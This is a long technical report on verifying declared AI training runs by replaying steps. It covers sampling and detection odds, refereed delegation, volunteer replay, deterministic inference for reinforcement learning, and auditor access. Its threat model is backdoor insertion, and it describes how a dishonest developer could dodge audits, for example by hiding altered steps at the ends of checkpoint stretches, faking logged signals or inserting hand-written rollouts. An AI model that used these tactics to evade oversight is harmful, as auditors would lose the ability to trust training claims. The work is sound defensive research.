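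It isn't clear that such a push could teach a model anything useful, but the backdoors that Donaghy and colleagues worry about may need only a small change. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could also miss a backdoor that a developer inserts by editing the weights slightly.

The OpGuard tests showed that a tolerance makes even accidental faults harder to pinpoint. Someone trying to stay below the threshold would presumably be even harder to catch.

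Exact comparison avoids this problem and uses the same rule for every layer and stage of training. The auditor doesn't need a reference run to calibrate the rule or a committee to interpret borderline results. These are substantial advantages when the parties to a dispute don't trust each other, because they would otherwise have to agree on thresholds beforehand.

### Questions that closeness can answer

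Whether close agreement is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. It probably suffices to establish roughly how much computing went into a declared run, because a developer who skipped a large part of the run would leave segments that don't replay even approximately. Memorisation tests can show whether the model trained on most of the data its developer claims. A customer could use either check to find out whether a contractor stopped early or fine-tuned a smaller model than agreed.

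A limit on how much computing a developer uses is harder to enforce, because it gives the developer a reason to underreport its use. Replay within a tolerance could expose a large amount of undeclared training inside a declared run if the auditor checks the segments where it took place, but it can't reveal a separate run that the developer never declared.

An auditor needs bit-for-bit agreement to rule out a few undeclared documents, one altered update or a slight edit to the weights. A customer could use a tolerance check to catch a contractor who skipped work, but would need exact replay to catch one who planted a backdoor.

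An auditor could check many segments approximately on whatever GPUs are available, then repeat the suspicious ones exactly on the original type of hardware. This would reduce false accusations, but the audit would miss any change small enough to pass the approximate check.

To test whether close agreement is enough, researchers could train a model with billions of weights in BF16 on several types of GPU and measure the honest spread for each layer throughout the run. An independent team could then try to plant a backdoor while staying within that spread. If skilled attackers repeatedly failed, developers would have much less reason to use exact kernels.

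## How much of a run an auditor would have to repeat

Even with an exact comparison, an auditor can detect an altered step only by repeating it. Repeating every step takes about as much computing as the original run, so most proposals have the auditor repeat a random sample. An auditor who repeats 1 per cent of the steps will almost certainly catch a developer who skipped a noticeable share of the work, but will probably miss one who added undeclared documents to a single step.

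### The chance of catching an altered step

Suppose a run has N steps and the developer altered k of them, so that their recorded results don't follow from their recorded inputs. The auditor picks s steps at random and repeats them. There are C(N, s) ways to choose s steps out of N, all equally likely, and C(N − k, s) of them avoid every altered step. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered step is therefore

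1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

Xia and colleagues use this formula in ReplayAudit, their system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning. If k is small compared with N, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered step is close to 1 − (1 − s/N)^k, because each altered step has a chance of about 1 − s/N of being left out. For a run of 100,000 steps and a sample of 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, with ten altered steps and over 99 per cent with 500.

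| Altered steps, out of 100,000 | Chance that a 1% sample includes one | Share of steps to sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 500 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If only one step was altered, the formula reduces to s/N, so an auditor who wants a 95 per cent chance of catching it has to repeat 95,000 of the 100,000 steps. No other way of choosing the sample improves on this unless the auditor has some clue about which step to check.

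An auditor can much more easily catch a developer who alters a fixed share of the run. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one, whether the run has 100,000 steps or ten million. A contractor who skips a tenth of the training to save money is therefore easy to detect.

Planting a backdoor may take far fewer steps. Donaghy and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of bad documents. If so, the cheat has more places to hide them in a longer run. Larger batches also help the cheat. Most steps of Open-1B contained 1,152 sequences, so a few hundred poisoned documents would fit into one step. Later training might remove a backdoor planted in a single step, but an auditor can't rely on that.

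A small chance of detection may still deter a developer with a lot to lose. If a developer gains G by cheating undetected and loses F if caught, and the chance of detection is p, then cheating is worthwhile on average only while (1 − p) × G is larger than p × F. The loss must be more than nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average at a 10 per cent chance of detection, and more than 99 times the gain at 1 per cent. Xia and colleagues add that deterrence needs enforceable penalties.

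### Steps between two checkpoints

The calculation so far leaves out the steps between the chosen step and the checkpoint before it, which the auditor also has to repeat. Open-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor checking one random step would have to repeat about 50 steps on average.

These lead-in steps add up quickly. In a run of 100,000 steps with the same checkpoint spacing, an auditor who checks a random sample of 1,000 steps (1 per cent) will repeat about 37 per cent of the run, even if they replay no stretch between checkpoints more than once.

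The extra work helps because the auditor can compare hashes at every repeated step, but it protects steps early in a stretch between checkpoints much better than late ones. The auditor repeats the first step after a checkpoint if the sample includes any of the 100 steps in that stretch, which happens about 63 per cent of the time, but repeats the last step only if the sample includes that very step, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A cheat who knows this will alter the last steps, and Xia and colleagues planted some of their test faults there.

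An auditor can close the gap by picking whole stretches at random and replaying each from one checkpoint to the next. Ten stretches of 100 steps are again 1 per cent of the run, and every step now has the same chance of being checked. A cheat would do best to bunch the altered steps together. If 500 altered steps fill five of the run's 1,000 stretches, a sample of ten stretches includes at least one of them only about 5 per cent of the time, whereas a sample of 1,000 separate steps would include an altered step over 99 per cent of the time.

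The developer can also do the lead-in work if it has published a hash of the full training state for every step, which both ReplayAudit and Open-1B provide for. When the auditor names a step, the developer reloads its own checkpoint, repeats the run through the preceding step and hands over the resulting state. The auditor checks that state against the published hash, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's replay, and then repeats only the named step.

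With this arrangement, the sampling formula applies exactly and the auditor repeats only 1 per cent of the run. The developer may have to repeat about another 36 per cent, but it can do so on the original cluster with ordinary run-to-run determinism. A smaller sample of 300 checks, which would catch a developer who altered 1 per cent of the steps, would involve repeating about 14 per cent of the run.

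### Choosing steps from the developer's own reports

Training programs already log signals that might show where something odd happened. ReplayAudit uses two of them, the change in the loss since the previous step and the size of the update to the weights. For each signal, the auditor's program measures how far a step lies from the median, relative to the usual spread, and adds the two scores. About four fifths of the checks go to the 15 per cent of steps with the highest totals, and the rest go to steps drawn at random from the others.

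Suppose a run has 200 steps, five of them altered, and the auditor can check only ten. Choosing all ten at random finds at least one altered step 23 per cent of the time. With the ranking, the suspicious group has 30 steps, and eight of the ten checks go to that group.

- If three of the five altered steps are in the group, the eight checks miss all three with a probability of 0.379. The other two checks miss the remaining altered steps with a probability of 0.948. Multiplying the two gives 0.36, so the chance of finding at least one altered step is 64 per cent.
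- If none of the five are in the group, only the two random checks can find one, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

This approach therefore depends on how well the signals pick out altered steps. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model six times. In three runs they used four times the agreed learning rate for five steps, and in the other three they skipped five updates. The suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps with a raised learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. The score probably missed most skipped updates, which have a size of zero, because honest updates varied so widely in size that zero was not especially far from the median.

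They then timed audits of a 1.5-billion-weight model over 100 training steps, checking enough steps to have at least a 90 per cent chance of directly picking an altered one.

| Planted fault | Checks, purely random | Checks, using the signals | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate raised at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate raised at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
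| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

In the first case the number of checks fell by two thirds but the time fell only by half, because each check still involves replaying the lead-in steps, and sometimes the stretch before the checkpoint as well, to confirm the previous step's loss. The random audit that caught the false update size in a 7-billion-weight model shows the same effect. The program repeated 34 steps to examine eight targets, which took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the whole 100-step training run.

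The savings are also a best case, because the researchers knew where the planted faults were when they worked out how many checks each method needed, and a real auditor would not. The developer also writes the reports used to choose which steps to check. When Xia and colleagues replaced the signals at the altered steps with smooth, normal-looking values, checking the suspicious group found none of those steps. On the 200-step run, a 90 per cent chance of catching an altered step then took 92 checks, compared with 74 when steps were chosen at random.

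A developer who makes false reports risks being caught, but only if the auditor chooses to replay the steps concerned. Signals are therefore more useful against a careless developer than a careful one. An auditor facing a careful developer should use most of the checks on randomly chosen steps. They should also watch the rounding, because with only four checks, ReplayAudit's rule would assign all four to the suspicious group.

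The random draw comes after the developer has sealed the records by publishing their final hash. The developer must get only one attempt, because each record contains some random padding, and a developer could otherwise seal the same run many times with different padding and get a different draw each time. With 500 altered steps and a 1 per cent sample, about one draw in 150 would miss them all. ReplayAudit's design prevents repeated attempts by having the auditor acknowledge one sealed record and then use the first public random value issued afterwards.

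ReplayAudit's record-keeping (hashing, committing and saving checkpoints) added less than 1 per cent to the step time in every test. Deterministic kernels added 13 to 50 per cent for the 7-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, so the checkpoints were small and loaded in about a tenth of a second. Full training of a large model would have far more state to hash and load. A replayed step took about 3.5 seconds, and all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly.

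### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Sampling leaves most of a run unchecked. Refereed delegation covers all of it by having several parties run the same job, while a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) developed the idea for ordinary programs, and Verde adapts it to machine learning. With two trainers, Arun and colleagues have the referee proceed as follows:

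1. Both trainers save a limited number of checkpoints, say 20, and send the referee their hashes. The referee finds the first pair that differ. The trainers rerun the stretch just before it with 20 finer checkpoints, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 5,000 steps, then 250, then 13, then one.
2. The trainers repeat the disputed step and record every operation in it, such as a matrix multiplication. Each record gives the type of operation, its connections to other operations, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record on which the trainers disagree.
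3. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation that both accept. Only if they disagree about the output does the referee recompute the operation.

A trainer can't change its account between the stages, because the operation records have to match the hash it sent at the start. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from the operation records of the latest step.

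With n checkpoints at each stage, a trainer repeats 1/n + 1/n² + 1/n³ + … of the run, which adds up to 1/(n − 1). That is 5.3 per cent for 20 checkpoints and 1 per cent for 100. Arun and colleagues estimate that storing 20 checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model takes a few hundred gigabytes and storing 100 takes a few terabytes, counting only the weights. The optimizer's values take twice as much space as the weights, so the totals would be about 1.9 and 9.6 terabytes.

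The referee's work is about a hundred times smaller than repeating a whole step. Even the largest operation in a typical language model, the multiplication of queries and keys in attention, splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. A customer could do the referee's work on an ordinary computer, without having to trust either trainer's result.

If at least one trainer is honest, Verde always accepts an honest trainer's result. If all the trainers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all cheat in the same way, there is no dispute to settle. The method also at least doubles the computing, because another trainer has to run the whole job.

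That is reasonable for a company that wants a small model fine-tuned and can hire two contractors who are unlikely to collude. It is much harder for a leading developer's main training run, because few others have a comparable cluster and the developer would have to give one of them its data. A referee could still use the narrowing procedure there to settle a mismatch between the developer and an auditor over a sampled step. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a client with this kind of evidence could refuse the model or take the trainer to court.

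### Sharing a whole run among volunteers

Gensyn addresses the limits of sampling by having many volunteers each repeat a small part of Open-1B's training until they have covered all 80,957 steps. The hashes identify the state before and after each step, so the separate checks can be combined. If every step passes its check and starts from the state in which the previous one ended, the whole run followed the published recipe from the starting weights to the final model.

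In Gensyn's speed tests, eight H100 GPUs processed 42,100 tokens per second without hashing, or about 5,260 each. A single H100 would therefore need about 15 minutes for a main-phase step, which has 4.72 million tokens. Steps in the last tenth of the training data are twice as large and would take half an hour. All 400 billion tokens would take one H100 about 2.4 years. These estimates leave out hashing and loading data, and a volunteer's own machine would usually be slower. At a hundredth of the H100's speed, one main-phase step would take about a day.

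However, a volunteer who picks a step at random would spend about 13 hours on an H100, mostly repeating the steps between the previous checkpoint and the chosen one. It would make more sense to give each volunteer a whole stretch between checkpoints. There are 810 of these, and each takes a little over a day on an H100, so 810 volunteers with one H100 each could check the entire run in a day or two. Publishing a checkpoint for every step would let people check single steps in 15 minutes, but the checkpoints would take up about 1.3 petabytes instead of 13 terabytes.

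The volunteers would need a coordinator, because if 810 people each picked a stretch at random, they would leave about 37 per cent of the stretches unchecked. Covering all of them this way would take nearly 6,000 picks on average. Someone who altered a single step would have a good chance of going undetected in a partly finished collective audit, just as they would if an auditor checked only a sample.

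Trusting the volunteers is a harder problem. Gensyn has already published the correct hashes, so a volunteer who does no work can report a match that looks the same as an honest one. Assigning several people to each stretch reduces the risk. If a fifth of the volunteers don't bother to check and three people take each stretch, about six of the 810 stretches will go unchecked. With five people per stretch, there will probably be none. These estimates assume that volunteers skip checks independently, and organised cheats could leave more stretches unchecked. False alarms are easier to deal with, because others can repeat the disputed step.

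Repeating the whole run looks achievable for an open model of this size. It takes about 21,000 GPU-hours, less than the original run, because the volunteers don't have to wait for data to travel between machines. It is also the only approach here that would reliably catch a single altered step.

### A model with a trillion weights

Auditing a trillion-weight model would change the storage needed more than the sampling calculation. A full checkpoint stores each weight and the optimizer's two averages for that weight at 4 bytes apiece, which comes to 12 terabytes, almost as much as the checkpoints for all 810 stretches of Open-1B combined. A thousand checkpoints take 12 petabytes.

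The developer can save space by keeping fewer checkpoints, but then each check takes longer. For a run of 100,000 steps:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Average steps to repeat per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 120 petabytes | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12 petabytes | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 petabytes | 500.5 |

Twelve petabytes would fill 600 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, which is probably manageable for a developer that can train such a model. The developer could also store less at a time by sealing the run in stages, as *SciCheck* does. With ten stages and checkpoints 100 steps apart, it would hold about 100 full checkpoints at once, or 1.2 petabytes, plus those the auditor had selected.

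Moving the data is harder. Transferring one 12-terabyte state over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 2.7 hours. Transferring the starting states for a sample of 1,000 separate steps would take 111 days, so the auditor would do better to run the audit on machines near the developer's storage. Holding one state in memory takes at least 150 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, unless the auditor keeps part of it on disk and accepts a slower replay.

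If the developer's steps take 30 seconds on 50,000 GPUs, one GPU would take 17 days to repeat a step. A cluster of 500 GPUs would take 50 minutes if they worked as efficiently. That cluster could repeat 300 steps in ten days, enough to catch a developer who falsified 1 per cent of the run, or a thousand steps in about five weeks. Repeating every step would take it almost ten years, so volunteers could not do it, and a developer who altered only a handful of steps would probably go undetected.

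The most useful experiment would find the smallest number of altered steps that leaves a lasting backdoor in a large model. If that number were in the hundreds, an auditor could repeat a sample of about 1 per cent of the steps, but if one altered step were enough, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

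## Repeating reinforcement-learning runs

The methods described so far assume that the training text exists before training starts, so that the developer can publish its hash and the auditor can load the right batch for any step. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its training text while it trains. An auditor who wants to repeat a step in full has to get the model to write the same text again, and one different token near the start can change all the text after it.

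### How a step produces its own data

A step of reinforcement learning for a language model goes roughly as follows.

1. An inference engine, which is software for running models quickly, loads the current weights and writes answers to a batch of prompts. Each answer is a rollout.
2. A grader gives each rollout a score, the reward. It might check a mathematical answer, run a program's tests or ask another model for an opinion.
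3. The training program calculates how likely the model was to write each rollout, and adjusts the weights to make the well-rewarded ones more likely.

In its simplest form, the update is

new weights = old weights + μ × average of [R(a) × gradient of log π(a)],

where a is a rollout, R(a) is its reward, π(a) is the probability the model gives it and μ is the learning rate.

The inference engine is usually separate from the training program and has its own kernels. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang often split each layer across several GPUs to generate text faster, while the training program divides the model differently to save memory.

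Rollouts by agents (models that use tools) also depend on systems outside the model. A web page may have changed by the time of the audit, or a test may time out on a busy machine. Developers can limit the problem by running the tools in a sealed copy of a computer system. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that gives each agent session its own isolated environment.

Timing can also affect what a run trains on. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries, explains that generating one batch of 32,000-token rollouts can take hours on a model with 32 billion weights, while the training GPUs sit idle. The libraries have therefore moved generation and training to separate groups of GPUs. Finished rollouts go into a buffer between the two groups, and new weights are transferred without either group waiting. A training batch may then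 contain text generated by older weights, and its contents can depend on which rollouts finished first, so an auditor needs a record of which weights generated each rollout and the order in which the rollouts finished.

### The share of training that this affects

Reinforcement learning used to be a small last stage of training, but it has grown. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a massive shift among leading developers from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to reinforcement learning.

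Nobody outside the companies seems to know precisely what share of compute goes to reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that 85 per cent of the compute for its model Composer 2.5 goes into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open-weight model. That figure includes further pretraining, so it is only an upper limit on the share for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin.

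Reinforcement learning probably takes up a larger share of a run's GPU time than of its arithmetic. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning that made up a third of a run's arithmetic would take half of its GPU time. An audit method that works only for pretraining could therefore miss a large part of a modern run.

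### Batch size and the changing answer

An inference engine can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the common explanation, GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Thread timing changes a sum when a kernel uses atomic additions, but the forward pass of a typical language model has none. In the company's demonstration, code multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and gets identical bits each time.

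A server can give different results for the same prompt because the batch varies. It processes each prompt together with whatever other requests have arrived, and how its kernels split their sums depends partly on batch size. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same requests at the same times, but users can't control each other's requests. In a training run the developer controls all the requests, though the batches can still vary as rollouts finish or wait for tools.

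Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the company used its batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

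The kernels mostly work by keeping each sum on one processing unit. For matrix multiplication, the engine uses one kernel configuration for every size of input, which makes it about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Attention is harder because a model writes one token at a time while attending to a long text, so the GPU has too little parallel work unless it splits the sums. The usual method chooses the number of pieces according to the load, while the batch-invariant kernel fixes their size. It always splits a sum over 1,000 keys into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of what else the GPU is doing.

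The engine also has to arrange stored and new tokens consistently. With blocks of 32, handling 80 stored keys and 48 new ones separately would take three blocks and two blocks, while handling all 128 together would take only four. The extra block boundary would change the rounding.

On one GPU, 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the kernels.

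### A cheaper engine and a repeatable run

SGLang soon offered a faster version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent compared with SGLang's normal mode, with a range of 24 to 46 per cent for its two faster attention kernels. These figures are only roughly comparable with Thinking Machines Lab's 62 per cent, since the tests used different text lengths and hardware.

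Much of the work went into how the engine splits long prompts. Suppose two 6,000-token prompts arrive and the engine can process 8,192 tokens at once. It would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, splitting one of the 2,048-token pieces that the attention kernel must keep whole. SGLang now takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next pass.

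Reinforcement learning also needs varied outputs, so the engine draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. To make the draws repeatable, SGLang calculates noise for each token from a seed, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed therefore always give the same choice. For example, if two tokens score 2.0 and 1.0 and their noise is 0.3 and 1.9, the totals are 2.3 and 2.9, and the engine picks the less likely token.

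LMSYS then combined this engine with slime, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, and used the deterministic Megatron and PyTorch settings described earlier for training. Two separate runs on Qwen3-8B gave identical curves. This is good evidence that a full reinforcement-learning run can be deterministic, although LMSYS reported matching curves rather than matching hashes, and the system's developers did both runs themselves.

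The 2025 version of SGLang's deterministic inference mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or more than two GPUs per copy of the model. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now gives a configuration for a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help when the engine splits a layer over a different number of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, trace this to two matrix multiplications in each block of the model, where every GPU calculates part of a sum. Their method, TBIK, fixes a single tree of additions for the whole sum:

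((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))

The order of addition is the same whether one GPU works through the whole tree, two GPUs each do half and add their results, or four each do a pair.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models with different batch sizes on up to eight GPUs. For Qwen3-8B on one set of competition problems, the twelve configurations gave an average of twelve different outputs per question with ordinary kernels, about eight with batch-invariant kernels, and one with TBIK added. Inference with both batch-invariant kernels and TBIK took 22 to 63 per cent longer than ordinary 16-bit inference. Batch invariance added 10 to 33 percentage points and TBIK another 5 to 30.

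### Matching generation to training

Developers have their own reason to want the engine and the training program to agree. If the two calculate different probabilities for the same text, the update moves the weights in a slightly wrong direction. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through a run when nothing corrected for this. Jiang, whose work on the problem is discussed below, cites a run at the company Fireworks in which a safeguard discarded about 45 per cent of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20.

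Correcting for the mismatch is less demanding than eliminating it. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the training program's probability to the engine's, up to a cap. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program gives it 0.25, the token counts 1.25 times. Thinking Machines Lab's run was also stable with a correction of this type, so a developer interested only in stability may not need the two programs to match bit for bit.

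The vLLM and TorchTitan teams produced the first open run in which the inference engine and the trainer computed matching bits. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how they checked every kernel in the forward pass and wrote matching backward passes. With matching bits, their 1.7-billion-weight model reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times as slow. The engine and trainer also took turns on one machine, which the teams call uncommon at large scale, and the teams had to keep two copies of the model's code identical. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) replaces the two copies with one and reports a sixfold speed-up from compilation.

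*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) goes further with a written contract that lists every choice that could change the bits, such as the kernels, the number formats and how sums are split. The engine and trainer each hash the contract and compare the results, and the software will not run with a number of GPUs that has not been shown to be safe. *IsoExec* covers several ways of splitting the model, including mixture-of-experts layers. An auditor could ask a developer to commit to such a hash before a run.

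Matching kernels is not enough for some newer models that replace part of attention with a running summary of the text, because training calculates the summary in large chunks and generation updates it token by token. The two methods' results for one layer differed by as much as 0.25. Jiang's solution first calculates the summary at the chunk boundaries, then runs the token-by-token method inside all the chunks in parallel. These layers then take 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as with the ordinary mixture of methods, whereas using the token-by-token method everywhere makes training take over four times as long.

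With IsoExec, the whole training step took 25 per cent longer than with the ordinary software, on eight H100 GPUs and a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues did see a gain with TBIK on a much smaller model, which solved 73 per cent of its problems instead of 60 per cent. The benefit to developers is uncertain, and may depend on how much the engine's and trainer's results differ to begin with. IsoExec still lacks support for context parallelism and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

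| System | Result stays the same when | Extra time and baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Batch size changes | 62% over ordinary vLLM |
| SGLang | Batch size changes | 34% over normal SGLang |
| TBIK | Batch size or tensor-parallel split changes | 22 to 63% over 16-bit inference |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Text passes from engine to trainer | 2.4 times the ordinary training run |
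| IsoExec | Text passes from engine to trainer, or several kinds of split change | 25% over ordinary SkyRL, the library it extends |

These engines mainly make the forward pass deterministic. Rhyner and colleagues list both the batch-invariant kernels and IsoExec as giving no guarantee for the backward pass, so a full replay also needs the deterministic training kernels described in earlier sections. The engines also don't guarantee bitwise-identical results on other manufacturers' chips. The closest option for generation is ReproFuse's cross-hardware linear layers, which cover only NVIDIA GPUs.

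A developer could also keep its ordinary kernels and record how the engine used them. *ScaleRLT* (2026), which concerns models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, logs which rollouts shared a batch, the schedule of steps and the kernel. Recalculated token probabilities matched the originals bit for bit in all 167 tests, including 36 in which the batch shrank as rollouts finished. The probabilities never matched when the experimenters replayed a batched rollout alone or changed the kernel, even though the two kernels had chosen the same tokens in every pair compared.

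*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) fixed its seeds but left PyTorch's strict switch off, based on an estimate that the switch would make training three to five times as slow on the project's NVIDIA GH200 hardware. The paper doesn't report a measured slowdown, and the newer engines suggest that a developer could get repeatable runs with a much smaller one.

### Auditing only the updates

The simplest audit treats the rollouts as data. Before each update, the developer publishes a hash of the batch, including the rewards and the probabilities that the inference engine recorded. The auditor later loads a checkpoint and the batch and repeats the update as they would for a pretraining step, without running an inference engine or any tools.

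The developer has to keep the rollouts, which are typically thrown away after the update, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). They are small enough to store easily. A batch of 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, takes about 260 megabytes, far less than a checkpoint of a large model.

Passing an audit of this kind shows that training on the published text produced the published weights, but not that the model wrote the text. A developer could insert hand-written rollouts that teach a backdoor and assign them high rewards, or generate a hundred answers to each prompt and keep the few that suit its purpose. The auditor can at least read the text, which outsiders usually can't.

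An auditor has to check the rewards separately. They can rerun a program's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the key. If the grader is a model, the auditor again faces the problem of repeating inference.

False probabilities could be harder to notice. With the correction described above, halving a token's recorded probability doubles its influence on the weights, unless the cap prevents it. Replaying the update with the false probabilities would still produce exactly the same weights.

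This kind of audit also does not cover the computing used to generate text. In Jiang's ordinary run, generation took 591 of the 1,225 seconds in a step, so an auditor checking a limit on total computing would have no evidence for about half of it.

### Repeating the generation as well

The auditor can instead load the weights that generated a batch, give them the same prompts and seeds, and compare the text. This would expose hand-written rollouts, but it requires repeatable inference during the original run. Even small differences between machines would be a problem. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, about a third of 4,096-token rollouts would diverge somewhere, and an honest developer would almost always fail an exact comparison of a batch.

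If the engine and trainer match bit for bit, an auditor can check a finished rollout without regenerating it token by token. A single forward pass calculates the model's scores at every position, and the auditor can add the seeded noise to those scores and check that each recorded token has the highest total at its position. The update needs nearly the same forward pass anyway, so the check would add little work if the current weights generated the text. If older weights generated it, the auditor needs those weights and a separate pass. This method follows from how IsoExec and SGLang work, but neither project reports using it for an audit.

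The seeds must come from a rule, such as a hash of a committed number and the prompt's position in the run. Otherwise, a developer could try thousands of seeds until the model wrote what the developer wanted. The auditor also needs a list of every rollout the engine started, because the developer could get the same result by discarding unwanted rollouts.

Replaying a run doesn't verify the answers the model received from tools. The developer can record and hash these answers, and the auditor can feed them to the model at the same points. This confirms that the model responded to them as claimed, but the developer could have invented a web page or altered a program's output. Sealed environments reduce this problem because the auditor can run the same commands in an archived copy. Answers from live websites or people can't be repeated.

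Neither kind of audit shows that the rewards encouraged good behaviour, just as replaying pretraining doesn't show that the declared data was harmless.

Auditing the updates seems achievable now for a developer that already trains deterministically, and it would be a sensible start. Auditing the generation as well would leave a dishonest developer much less room to cheat, but the best current evidence suggests it would add perhaps 25 per cent to the time per step. Cryptographic proofs of inference might eventually let auditors check the generation without repeating it.

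There appears to be no published case of an outside party repeating a reinforcement-learning run bit for bit. slime's documentation includes a script for a model with half a billion weights, so many laboratories could run a small test. An independent group would provide more useful evidence by replaying both the text generation and the weight updates for several steps of a large tool-using model, and publishing how many tokens, tool responses and final hashes failed to match.

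## Secrecy, access and checking without repetition

An auditor can repeat a training step only if the developer hands over everything that went into it. Gensyn could share that material for Open-1B because it planned to publish everything anyway. Leading developers treat the same material as their most valuable secrets, so an auditor has to limit what it sees or find a way to check the run without repeating it.

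### What the auditor has to see

ReplayAudit assumes a cooperative arrangement. Xia and colleagues let the auditor inspect the model, the checkpoints and the batches, along with the developer's commitments and logs. To replay part of a large pretraining run, an auditor would need:

- the training text for the chosen steps, in its original order
- the code and settings, which reveal the model's architecture and the training recipe
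- a checkpoint with the full training state
- the archived software image, including any private kernels
- the original type of hardware, or kernels that give the same bits on other hardware.

Checking only a sample of training steps limits how much of the data the auditor sees, but it still exposes the whole model. In a run of 100,000 steps, an auditor who checks 300 at random needs only 0.3 per cent of the training text, provided the developer itself repeats the steps leading up to each one. However, the auditor also needs the starting state for each sampled step, which contains a complete copy of the model at that point. A copy from late in the run is worth nearly as much as the finished model, and a thief could complete the training cheaply. Handing over one late copy is therefore a greater risk to the developer than handing over all 300 batches of text.

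The data raise other problems. They often belong to someone else, and a publisher may have licensed its archive for training but not for inspection by outsiders. Web text and chat logs contain personal information, and a developer facing copyright lawsuits has a reason not to let anyone read its training data.

When a customer pays a provider to fine-tune a closed model, the customer owns the data and the provider owns the weights. The customer has the strongest reason to want an audit but can't replay the training run, because it never receives the model.

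### Where the replay could take place

Open release solves the access problem completely and lets anyone check the auditor's work. But a company that sells access to its model would lose its product, and nobody could recall a dangerous model after publication.

If the audit takes place in a secure room at the developer's site, the weights can stay there. The auditor works on the developer's machines and leaves with a list of which hashes matched. Because the original hardware is already on site, run-to-run determinism is enough, and the developer can avoid the much slower kernels that give identical results on any chip.

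Because the developer controls the site, it could rig the cluster to return the recorded hash without doing the calculation. The auditor could make cheating harder by installing the software from its own copy and recomputing a few randomly chosen operations on a computer it brought, much as the referee in Verde recomputes a disputed operation. A determined government could probably still cheat.

A neutral facility, such as the isolated cluster Shavit proposed, removes that worry but creates others. The developer has to copy its weights to someone else's building, and a facility that served several companies would hold checkpoints from all of them, making it an exceptionally attractive target for thieves. The facility would also have far fewer GPUs than the developer, so the replay would need layout invariance or a program that imitates the original layout.

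| Arrangement | Who can see the weights and data | Sameness the replay needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everyone | Cross-hardware, if volunteers use their own machines | Irreversible, and unsuitable for commercial or dangerous models |
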